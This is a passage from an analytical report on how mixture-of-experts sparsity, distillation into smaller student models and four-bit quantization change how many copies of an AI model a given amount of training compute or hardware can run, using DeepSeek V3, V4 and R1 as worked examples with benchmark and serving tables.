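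The shared expert seems to be worth the compute it uses. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) finds that sparse models with shared experts perform significantly better than those without.

Training can go wrong if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, because the other experts then improve very little and the chips that hold the popular ones become a bottleneck. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on an adjustable bias for each expert. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when it picks the top eight, but not when it weights their outputs. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underloaded ones by the same amount.

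DeepSeek tested this on a model with 20.9 billion active parameters, trained on 578 billion tokens. Compared with the usual penalty, the bias method raised the score on grade-school maths problems from 70.7 to 74.5 percent and on a programming test from 40.2 to 46.3 percent. The MMLU score fell slightly, from 68.3 to 67.2 percent.

### Copies per training run stay near 3D

Training and running the model both use only the active parameters for each token, so their number cancels out and the training compute is still enough to process 3D tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, that is 44.4 trillion tokens, or what 141,000 copies would process in a year.

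The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which trained on slightly more text, and with a hypothetical dense model of 671 billion parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Copies for a year on the training compute | Copies on 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 141,000 | 1.35 million |
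| Imaginary dense model of the same total size | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 141,000 | 75,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 148,000 | 120,000 |

The three training runs support almost the same number of copies. But the same data centre could run 18 times as many copies of DeepSeek-V3 as of the imaginary dense model, and 11 times as many as of Llama 3 405B. DeepSeek also needed less than a tenth of Meta's training compute.

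These numbers matter only if the sparse model is as good. DeepSeek ran the same tests on its own model and two dense ones, all before post-training:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 (37 billion active) | Llama 3 405B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.1% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 64.4% | 52.8% | 58.3% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 61.6% | 49.0% | 54.4% |
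| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2% | 54.9% | 53.0% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 82.9% | 82.7% | 71.9% |
| RACE-High (reading) | 51.3% | 56.8% | 50.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 matches or beats Llama 3 405B on most of these tests, but sparsity doesn't explain all of that. Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also beats Llama 3 405B on both exam tests and on MATH, with less than a fifth of its parameters. Differences in training data and methods probably account for much of the gap. DeepSeek-V3 beats Qwen2.5 on every test in the table with about half the active parameters. Its lead is largest on harder mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The lead on general knowledge suggests that parameters can be useful for storing facts even if most of them are idle at any one time.

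### Sparse and dense models at equal compute

Controlled experiments give a cleaner comparison, though at much smaller scale. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and fitted one loss formula to both dense and sparse models. The formula has the same form as Chinchilla's, but its size and text penalties also depend on the number of experts. In their models, the router sends each token to one expert.

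For a fixed training budget, they found that adding experts always lowers the loss, as long as the developer also adjusts the model's size and the amount of text. The best sparse model has fewer active parameters than the best dense model and trains on more tokens:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best dense model | Best model with 32 experts | Copies of the sparse model, relative to the dense one |
|---|---|---|---|
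| 10²⁰ | 1.7 billion parameters, 9.7 billion tokens | 0.67 billion active, 24.9 billion tokens | 2.6 |
| 10²¹ | 5.7 billion parameters, 29.3 billion tokens | 2.85 billion active, 58.4 billion tokens | 2.0 |
| 10²² | 18.8 billion parameters, 88.6 billion tokens | 12.2 billion active, 136.9 billion tokens | 1.5 |

The last column, calculated from their figures, applies to both measures of copies because the two models in each row use the same training compute. Sparsity can therefore raise copies per training run a little, but only by making it worthwhile to train on more text. The gain shrinks as budgets grow. DeepSeek-V3's budget was over 300 times the largest in the table, so at that scale most of the benefit would probably be a better model rather than more copies per training run. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that sparse models save more training compute, compared with equally good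 dense ones, as model size increases.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) at Apple reached similar conclusions in *Parameters vs FLOPs*. They held training compute fixed and varied the total number of parameters and the sparsity, which they define as the share of experts that stay idle for a given token. At every budget they tried, sparser models had lower loss, more total parameters and fewer active ones. When total parameters are capped, the best sparsity is intermediate, because a small model that is also very sparse has too few active parameters. The best sparsity rises with the size of the model.

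Abnar and colleagues also found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss, though on most kinds of test, loss predicted scores equally well for both. They suspect this is because sparse models do less computation per token, but say this needs more analysis. When they prompted the models to reason in steps before answering, sparse models gained more than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 trails Llama 3 405B on one reading test, RACE, but beats it on another, DROP, by 89.0 percent to 86.0. If sparse models do need longer reasoning to match dense ones on some tasks, each copy would finish fewer of those tasks per day.

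Both studies count FLOP and assume that chips perform them equally fast in every model. Real chips do less useful arithmetic per second when a model is very sparse, because they spend more time moving data. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) measured this effect at Amazon in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. With a fixed number of FLOP, their fitted loss kept falling until 98.5 percent of parameters were idle, the highest share they covered. When they instead fixed the hardware at four servers for five days, models more than 96 percent sparse could not complete the planned training, and the best model was less sparse. Test runs with up to 250 billion total parameters confirmed the predicted change in the ranking of models. DeepSeek-V3 is 94.5 percent sparse by their definition, although the best level depends on the cluster.

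### One day of DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek published enough data to compare the 3D formula with a real service. In an overview of its inference system, the company gave totals for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. The service ran V3 and R1, a reasoning model built from V3 with the same architecture, on an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, or 1,814 chips. This is close to the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. DeepSeek used the same number formats as in training, so lower precision doesn't distort the comparison.

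Users sent 608 billion input tokens that day, and the models wrote 168 billion output tokens. The system had already processed 342 billion of the input tokens in earlier requests, for example as the first part of a continuing conversation, so it loaded the stored results from disk. It had to compute the other 266 billion input tokens and all the output tokens, or 434 billion in total.

Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 5.6 million tokens per chip-hour. If running the model takes a third as much compute per token as training it, each chip should process 16.7 million tokens an hour when running the model, and 1,814 chips should process 726 billion tokens a day.

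| Tokens over the day | Amount | Share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by 3D for the same chips | 726 billion | 100% |
| All input and output, including stored input | 776 billion | 107% |
| Newly computed input, plus output | 434 billion | 60% |
| Output only | 168 billion | 23% |

Sixty percent is a good result for a formula that counts only arithmetic. The shortfall comes mostly from writing. DeepSeek runs reading and writing on separate servers, and reports that each server reads 73,700 tokens a second (including stored ones) or writes 14,800. At those speeds, the day's input would occupy about 95 servers and the output about 131, which together match the reported average. The 3D formula predicts 37,000 tokens a second per server. Excluding stored input, the reading servers computed about 32,000, or 87 percent of the prediction, while the writing servers reached only 40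 percent.

Writing is slower because the chips spend so much time fetching data from memory. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its record of earlier text to 576 numbers per token in each layer, or about 35,000 in total, roughly half as many as Llama 3 8B. But the average output token that day had 4,989 tokens of text before it, so the chips had to read about 175 million numbers to write it. At 16 bits per number, and at the speed the chips were writing, each chip had to read about 650 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek's attention software can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second on an H800, so these records took up over a fifth of that speed, not counting the parameters.

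An operator can get more total output from a chip by processing more sessions together, but each session then runs more slowly, and users expect answers at a reasonable speed. *InferenceX Articles*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, describes this trade-off as one that every inference system faces. DeepSeek's service generated 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user. Demand also varied over the day, so DeepSeek used up to 278 servers at peak times and moved some to research and training at night, which avoided much of the waste from idle chips.

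At 10 output tokens a second each, about 194,000 copies would produce the day's output. The 3D formula predicts 840,000 copies for the same chips, more than four times as many. The lower speed accounts for a factor of 1.7 in this gap. Counting only output, when the chips also had to read input, accounts for a factor of 2.6. Pre-training V3 took 2,048 chips about 54 days. Those chips could then run 950,000 copies for another 54 days according to the formula, or about 220,000 at the efficiency of DeepSeek's real service.

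Both the training and the service ran far below the chips' peak speed. V3's training did about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second on each chip, a quarter of the 1.35 × 10¹⁵ that DeepSeek's 8-bit matrix multiplication software can reach on this generation of chips. The service reached about 15 percent. Both fractions fall within the ranges Epoch AI assumes for pre-training and for reinforcement learning.

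Engineers outside DeepSeek have since reached similar or higher speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip server, with inputs of about 2,000 tokens. The output figure is 1.5 times DeepSeek's, but it comes from a benchmark with steady traffic, while DeepSeek's is averaged over a day of real use. The open-source project vLLM reports 2,200 tokens a second per chip on the newer H200, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests, mainly because of better software.

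### Why small operators gain less

A sparse model's parameters take up memory even when idle. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 1,250 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or about half that at 8 bits. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so even the 8-bit version would leave almost no room for users' sessions. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would need the same amount of arithmetic per token and fit on one chip.

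When memory is scarce, a dense model can be the better choice. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for different training budgets and amounts of memory, with room for 16,000 tokens of stored context. With 10²⁴ FLOP of training, the best model for a single 80-gigabyte chip is dense. With 640 gigabytes, it has 16 experts. With smaller training budgets, sparse models are better even on modest hardware, because the best models are small enough to fit. At 10²¹ FLOP, 16 experts are best on a 24-gigabyte gaming card.

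Sparse models also need many users at once. Chips work efficiently when they load a set of parameters once and apply it to many tokens. In DeepSeek-V3, each expert receives on average one token in 32. Suppose an operator has 100 simultaneous sessions. If the router spreads tokens evenly, about 96 percent of the experts in each layer will receive at least one token. The chips must then read almost the whole model from memory to write 100 tokens, or about 6.4 billion parameters per token. With a dense model of 37 billion parameters, they would read 0.37 billion per token, a seventeenth as much. A large sparse model with few users therefore loses much of the benefit of doing less arithmetic, because the chips must read more parameters from memory for each token.

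DeepSeek solved this by pooling sessions across many servers. A writing unit in its 2025 service had 18 servers with 144 chips. Each chip held two of the 256 routed experts per layer, plus the shared expert and a full copy of the attention parameters, or about 22 billion parameters based on the published layer sizes. At the reported speeds, the unit wrote for about 12,700 sessions at once, or 88 per chip, so each chip read only about 250 million parameters per token. The chips had room for that many sessions because V3 compresses its record of earlier text. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) also describes how smaller records allow larger batches, which let the chips process experts more efficiently.

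Few operators have enough users to keep a system like this busy. A reading unit takes another 32 chips, so the smallest version of DeepSeek's arrangement has 176. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek uses in its own estimates, they cost about $8,400 a day regardless of the number of users. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, models the effect of scale from hardware properties and concludes that output per server rises with the number of servers that share the experts.

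Spreading experts over many chips adds a third kind of overhead, since the chips must exchange tokens in every layer. DeepSeek found that this communication would take about as long as the computation during training, and designed its software to do both at once. It reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for moving data. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because links inside a server were about three times as fast as links between servers.

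Faster links between chips can make R1 much cheaper to run. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* ("performance per dollar") compares Nvidia chips of the same generation in ordinary servers and in racks that link 72 chips directly. At 88 tokens a second per user, R1 costs $0.13 per million output tokens on the ordinary servers and $0.07 on the rack. At 162 tokens a second, it costs $1.18 and $0.38. At 235 tokens a second, the ordinary servers are cheaper, at $2.77 against $3.27. These tests use four-bit precision and short requests, with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

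An AI company that runs copies in its own large data centres can mostly manage these overheads. But the FLOP count will overstate how many copies a university, a small company or someone with stolen model weights could run on a few servers.

### DeepSeek V4 and other models of 2026

DeepSeek made its next generation sparser and trained it on about twice as much text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. V4-Pro, which Epoch AI used for one of its counts of AI agents, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active.

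| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Copies for a year on the training compute | Copies on 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 141,000 | 1.35 million |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 304,000 | 3.8 million |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 314,000 | 1.0 million |

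Copies per training run doubled from V3 to both V4 models because the amount of training text doubled. The number of copies on fixed hardware rose almost threefold for V4-Flash and fell by a quarter for V4-Pro.

V4-Flash combines sparsity with overtraining. It was trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per active parameter, compared with 1,900 for Llama 3 8B. Before post-training, it beats V3.2, a later version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, although its pre-training used about a quarter less compute than V3's. It recalls fewer facts than V4-Pro, which DeepSeek attributes to V4-Flash's smaller total size. It can match V4-Pro on reasoning tests if it uses more reasoning tokens, so it loses part of its advantage in number of copies on hard problems.

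DeepSeek also changed how the router works. The first few layers, which were dense in V3, now have experts too, and a fixed rule chooses the experts for each token based on the token's identity. After redesigning how it divides the work among chips, the company dropped the limit on how many servers a token's experts can occupy.

The largest savings are for long texts, where the count of 2 FLOP per active parameter is least accurate. V4 merges the records of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries. In some layers it then looks up only the most relevant entries, and in others it compresses the records further and reads all of them. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much memory for stored context, even though it has more active parameters. V4-Flash needs 10 percent of the arithmetic and 7 percent of the memory. DeepSeek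 pre-trained V3 on sequences of at most about 4,000 tokens, far shorter than the contexts in which AI agents often work. Savings that apply mainly to long contexts therefore reduce the compute and memory needed to run such agents much more than those needed for this kind of training, so they can raise the number of copies per training run as well as per unit of compute.

Agents also reuse most of their input. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* replays real coding sessions, in which the context grows with each turn and the system loads most of each request from storage instead of computing it again. For this kind of work, the speed of moving stored context matters more than the amount of arithmetic.

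V4-Pro is harder to serve than V3 because it is larger, although DeepSeek stores most of the experts' parameters in four bits. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running it on Nvidia's H20, a chip with less computing power and no built-in support for four-bit arithmetic. The engineers used several configurations because no single one worked well for short requests, long contexts and fast responses. It can also take time to adapt software to a new design. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold improvement in serving performance within 26 days. An estimate of how many copies of a new model could run on its release day should allow for this delay.

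V4-Pro performed about as well on tests of agent work as Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, sparse models from two other Chinese companies, and slightly worse than the best closed models of the time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, reports that V4.1-Flash matches V4-Pro before post-training, with far fewer active parameters and much less memory for stored context. V4.1-Flash also predicted unseen text better than both V4 models in all of DeepSeek's tests. A few months after V4-Pro's release, a company with a fixed number of chips could therefore replace it with more copies of a similarly capable model.

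## DeepSeek-R1's student models: distillation into smaller networks

A developer that has a strong model can use it to train a smaller one that costs less to run. This is called distillation, and the two models are called the teacher and the student. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model built on V3, along with six students of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives test scores for every size, so each student's lower running cost can be compared with its drop in scores.

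### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The original distillation method trains the student on the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose a training text reads "she put the cup on the shelf". In ordinary training, "shelf" is the right answer and every other token is equally wrong. A good teacher might give "table" 60 percent, "shelf" 30 percent and "floor" 10 percent. The student learns to match all of these probabilities at once, whereas it would need many similar sentences to learn them from ordinary text.

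The two losses for one token are:

ordinary loss = −log q(token in the text)

distillation loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

Here q is the student's probability, p is the teacher's, and the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. Developers can also mix the two losses. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations of why distillation works, including that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information, and notes that researchers have not agreed on one.

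The teacher must process every token the student trains on. With a student of N_S parameters and a teacher with N_T active parameters, each token takes 6N_S + 2N_T operations, compared with 6N_S without a teacher. For an 8-billion-parameter student and a teacher with V3's 37 billion active parameters, that is 122 billion operations instead of 48 billion, or 2.5 times as many. With the dense Llama 3 405B as the teacher, each token would take 18 times as many operations as training without one.

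The second method uses only the teacher's written answers. The teacher answers a large set of questions, and the student trains on the answers as if they were ordinary text. Each position gives the student one token instead of a full set of probabilities, but anyone who can send questions to a model can use this method.

In both methods, the student is trained on text that it did not write. When it later writes its own answers, an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in its training. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own answers. The student writes an answer, the teacher calculates its own probabilities at each position, and the student's parameters are adjusted to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Each token takes 2N_S operations for the student to write, 2N_T for the teacher to process and 6N_S for the student to train on,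 a total of 138 billion in the example above. The teacher only processes existing text, which chips do more efficiently than writing new text, but the developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities.

### How DeepSeek trained the students

DeepSeek trained the student models on written answers. A version of R1 from partway through training answered each question several times, and DeepSeek kept only answers that were correct, readable and didn't mix languages. This gave about 600,000 examples, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others, such as writing and factual questions, partly from V3's own fine-tuning data. The average example has 5,355 tokens, so the whole set has about 4.3 billion. DeepSeek reports that creating the data took 5,000 chip-hours, or about $10,000. By comparison, V3's pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours.

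DeepSeek made the students by further training existing models, four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's Llama models, on the examples for two or three passes each. Three passes for the 8-billion-parameter student take about 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations. One server with eight H800 chips could finish them in under three days at the speed V3's training reached.

Reinforcement learning, the method that produced R1's own reasoning, worked less well on small models. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model brought no real improvement on a mathematics contest, because the model began to repeat itself as its answers grew longer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did improve, solving 47 percent of the contest problems after more than 10,000 training steps in which it wrote over 5 million answers. The same base model solved 72.6 percent when it was instead trained by distillation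 on 800,000 examples.

### Scores and running cost

R1 and its students took the same five tests. AIME is an American contest for strong high-school students, GPQA asks multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level, and LiveCodeBench and Codeforces use programming problems. V3, which answers without long reasoning, is a second point of comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
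|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2029 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1633 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1691 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1481 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1205 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1189 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
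| V3 | 39.2% | 90.2% | 59.1% | 36.2% | 1134 |

The next table gives the running cost, calculated from the parameter counts. R1 has the same 37 billion active parameters as V3.

| Model | Arithmetic per token, relative to R1 | Copies on 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | Parameters to store, relative to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 1 | 1.35 million | 1 |
| Llama 70B student | 1.9 | 710,000 | 1/10 |
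| Qwen 32B student | 0.86 | 1.6 million | 1/21 |
| Qwen 14B student | 0.38 | 3.6 million | 1/48 |
| Llama 8B student | 0.22 | 6.3 million | 1/84 |
| Qwen 7B student | 0.19 | 7.1 million | 1/96 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 0.04 | 33 million | 1/450 |

The 7B student does about a fifth of R1's arithmetic per token. It keeps most of R1's score on MATH, where R1 is close to the maximum, but much less of it on the harder tests. The 32B and 70B students both score lower than R1 on all five tests. The 32B student saves only 14 percent of the arithmetic and the 70B student needs almost twice as much as R1, so neither makes sense for an operator with a large data centre.

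The 14B student looks like the most efficient, because it matches or beats V3 on every test with 38 percent of the arithmetic per token. But it writes much longer answers than V3. The students' mathematics training examples averaged about 6,100 tokens. On a set of 2024 contest problems, R1 used 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, wrote 711. If a student uses ten times as many tokens per problem as V3, it needs more arithmetic per problem, even though it needs less per token.

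The small students still get more correct answers per unit of compute than R1, whose answers are probably of similar length. The 7B student gets about 3.7 times as many on AIME and 3 times as many on LiveCodeBench. This advantage is useful only if someone can tell which answers are correct and the student can solve the problems people need solved. DeepSeek also let each student try every AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer. The 7B student then scored 83.3 percent, better than R1 with one attempt per problem, but the 64 attempts take about 12 times as much compute as R1's single attempt.

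All five tests measure reasoning. DeepSeek published no scores for the students on tests of factual knowledge, where a model with a tenth or a hundredth of the parameters is likely to lose more than on reasoning.

### Savings in memory and savings in arithmetic

The larger students are useful mainly to operators with little hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, the 32B student takes 64 gigabytes and just fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, while R1 needs more memory than an eight-chip server has. With 100 simultaneous sessions, the student reads 0.32 billion parameters from memory for each token it generates, a twentieth as many as R1, although both models do nearly the same amount of arithmetic.

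This advantage disappears at DeepSeek's scale. With 88 sessions per chip, the 32B student would read about 360 million parameters per token, compared with about 250 million for R1.

When answers are long, even the 8B student mostly saves arithmetic, because it stores nearly twice as many numbers as R1 for each token of earlier text. Suppose an operator served the Llama 8B student to 88 sessions per chip, each with 5,000 tokens of earlier text, the average for DeepSeek's service. For each token generated, the chip would read about 90 million parameters and 330 million stored numbers, 420 million in total. R1 on DeepSeek's system reads almost the same total, with 250 million parameters and 175 million stored numbers. The student needs less than a quarter of the arithmetic, but if memory speed is the limit, a chip would generate about as many tokens with either model. Adding sessions would reduce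 only the parameters read per token.

In this situation, an operator can therefore gain at most a factor of 4.6 by replacing R1 with the 8B student, unless the student's records are also made smaller.

### Copies per training run

Distillation involves two training runs, so the number of copies depends on which of them the forecaster counts. If the teacher trained on D_T tokens and the student on D_S, the compute for both could run the student on

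3D_S + 3D_T × (N_T ÷ N_S)

tokens. The first term is the usual 3D. The second is the teacher's own 3D, multiplied by the ratio of its size to the student's. Without the second term, the size of the student makes no difference to the result.

The Llama 8B student is the easiest to work through, because Meta published how much text it used to pre-train the base model:

| Training included | Compute (FLOP) | Copies of the student for a year |
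|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 120 |
| The same, plus Meta's pre-training of Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 143,000 |
| The same, plus DeepSeek's pre-training of V3 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 794,000 |

R1's reinforcement learning is missing from the last row, but it took only about 5 percent as many chip-hours as V3's pre-training.

A developer that trains the teacher itself can use the same chips to run copies of the student, so the estimate should include the teacher's training compute. The compute for V3's pre-training could run 141,000 copies of R1 for a year or 651,000 of the 8B student. The increase is 4.6-fold, the same as on fixed hardware, because the teacher's training compute doesn't depend on the student's size. The same compute could run about 3.5 million copies of the 1.5B student, but that model fails seven in ten AIME problems. A forecast that combines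 R1's ability with the number of copies of a smaller student therefore overstates what the developer can run.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, ran what they describe as the largest controlled study of distillation. Their students and teachers had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, on text the teachers had not seen.

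They ran three sets of experiments. In the first, six teachers trained by the Chinchilla rule each taught students of many sizes, with the students' compute held at fixed levels. In the second, they kept four students fixed and varied the teachers' size and training text. In the third, they paired ten teachers with students of five sizes and several amounts of text. They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1 percent. It resembles the Chinchilla formula but starts from the teacher's loss.

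Teachers with the same loss produced equally good students, regardless of the teachers' size or training text. Beyond some point, the student got worse as the teacher improved, an effect that researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues reproduced it in a simple mathematical model, where a stronger teacher's output includes more patterns that the student cannot represent, and the student imitates them at the expense of patterns it can represent.

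Whether distillation saves compute depends on what the developer has to pay for:

| What the developer pays for | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Only the student's training | Better up to a budget that grows with the student's size, then no better |
| The student's training and the teacher's reading | Also better at modest budgets, though by less |
| Training the teacher, with its probabilities stored for reuse | Worse for a single student, and equal at very large budgets |
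| Training the teacher and its reading, for one student | Worse, and equal at very large budgets |

Distillation speeds up learning but does not raise the limit set by the student's size, so a model of the same size trained without distillation catches up if it has enough text. Training the strongest possible model of a given size took less compute without distillation, even when the teacher's compute was not counted.

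The paper's appendix reports that distillation saves about a quarter of the compute for a 500-million-parameter student and half for a 10-billion-parameter one, each trained to a particular loss. It attributes these savings to the case where all the compute is counted, including the teacher's training, which contradicts the rest of the results. The savings make sense only if the teacher already exists.

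The best kind of teacher also depends on whether the developer has to train it. If the teacher already exists and the developer only has to run it, it should be as small as possible for its quality, so an overtrained teacher is best. If the developer must train the teacher but can store its probabilities and use them for many students, a compute-optimal teacher is best. A sparse teacher such as V3 should also take little compute to run, because only its active parameters are used for each token, but all the models in the study were dense.

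### Shrinking a large model or overtraining a small one

Some critics of overtraining argue that developers should not train small models far beyond the Chinchilla rule, because users care about the best model they can afford to run, which need not have started out small. A large compute-optimal model reaches a lower loss for the same training budget. The developer could then shrink it, by distillation or by storing it in fewer bits, and might lose only a little of that advantage.

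The compute used to train Llama 3 8B could instead train a compute-optimal model of about 77 billion parameters. The Chinchilla formula predicts that the larger model's loss would be 0.02 to 0.03 lower, depending on how one rounds the formula's exponents. For distillation to produce a better 8B model, shrinking the large model to a tenth of its size would have to raise the loss by less than that, and the distillation would need extra compute. The real gap between the two models is probably somewhat larger, since Sardana and colleagues found that extra text helps less than the formula predicts.

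Busbridge and colleagues found that when a developer wants one small model and has no teacher, training a large model and distilling it gives a worse result than using the same compute to train the small model directly. They point out that this is expected, because otherwise imitating a model of the text would beat learning from the text itself. The critics are right when the large model exists anyway or when one teacher serves many students, and large developers are often in this position. Llama 3 405B took about 50 times as much compute to train as the 8B model, and Meta would have trained it in any case.

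The study is a limited test of this argument because it measured loss on web text and trained students on teachers' probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues say they cannot be sure the findings extend to students trained on written answers, and that their web text is poorly suited to studying reasoning. R1's students learned a skill that is rare in web text, and no amount of ordinary pre-training would have been an obvious substitute for distillation. DeepSeek also did not have to choose between overtraining and distillation, because its Llama 8B student was already overtrained when it learned to reason from a large model.

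The comparison also assumes that fresh text is plentiful. Kim and colleagues, who trained on only 200 million tokens, got better results by averaging the predictions of eight models of 300 million parameters each, but this took eight times as much compute per token. They then distilled the group into a single model of the same size, which kept 83 percent of the improvement over the best individual model. Even distilling a model into a student of its own size lowered the loss. Training the eight teachers took at least eight times as much compute as training one such model, so that compute could run at least eight times as many copies of the student. When text is scarce, a developer can therefore use extra training compute and distillation to get a better model without increasing the compute each copy needs.

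### Distillation in commercial models

Several companies already train small models this way. Busbridge and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Gemini, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's models as cases where pre-training with a teacher gave better results than pre-training without one. They also cite one study that found the opposite.

OpenAI's "mini" models are probably the most widely used students. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI infers from their speed that they could have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge, and they score well below the larger models on some benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be better suited to particular benchmarks than to general work.

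In the same essay, Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation gives a several-fold saving, across a broad range of abilities, in the compute a developer needs to match a stronger competitor. On MATH, R1's students matched models that had used many times more pre-training compute, but their advantage on GPQA was much smaller. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, though other improvements contributed. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. A several-fold saving would increase the number of copies by less than the 1.5B student's factor of 25 suggests.

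### When the teacher belongs to another company

A company can also distil a competitor's model by collecting its answers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. They allege that the six companies took billions of tokens from American models, partly through resellers that hid who was asking. The agencies accept that distillation is itself a legitimate technique.

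They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained this way. Their evidence about R1 is hard to assess because the list of models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after both. Only later versions of R1 and V3 could have learned from those. DeepSeek states that V3's pre-training text consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

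A company that distills another developer's model can get a capable student without the compute spending or large cluster that such a model would normally require. Fine-tuning the Llama 8B student takes one server a few days, and the compute for that step could run only 120 copies for a year. To run many copies, the company has to buy or rent chips separately, and the number then depends on how many copies each unit of compute can run. A forecaster who infers such a company's population of AI workers from the ability of its best model would overestimate it.

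A company that trains on a competitor's answers still needs compute of its own. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected as much as 100 billion tokens from Claude, over 20 times the data that trained R1's students. Even so, it expects distillation to shrink a tenfold compute gap by a few times but not close it, partly because companies still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves. The owners of the strongest models can also limit who has access to them.

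## gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking: models served in four-bit precision

The copy counts so far treat every FLOP alike, but chips do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer bits. A developer can train a model in 8 or 16 bits and then reduce it to 4 bits for serving, which is called quantization and may let the same chips run more copies. In 2025, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released open models, gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking, that they had already prepared for four-bit use.

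### What four bits can hold

A number format is a way of storing a number in a fixed set of bits. BF16, a common 16-bit format for training, has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent that sets the number's size and seven for its digits. The four-bit format FP4 has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the digits. It can hold only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

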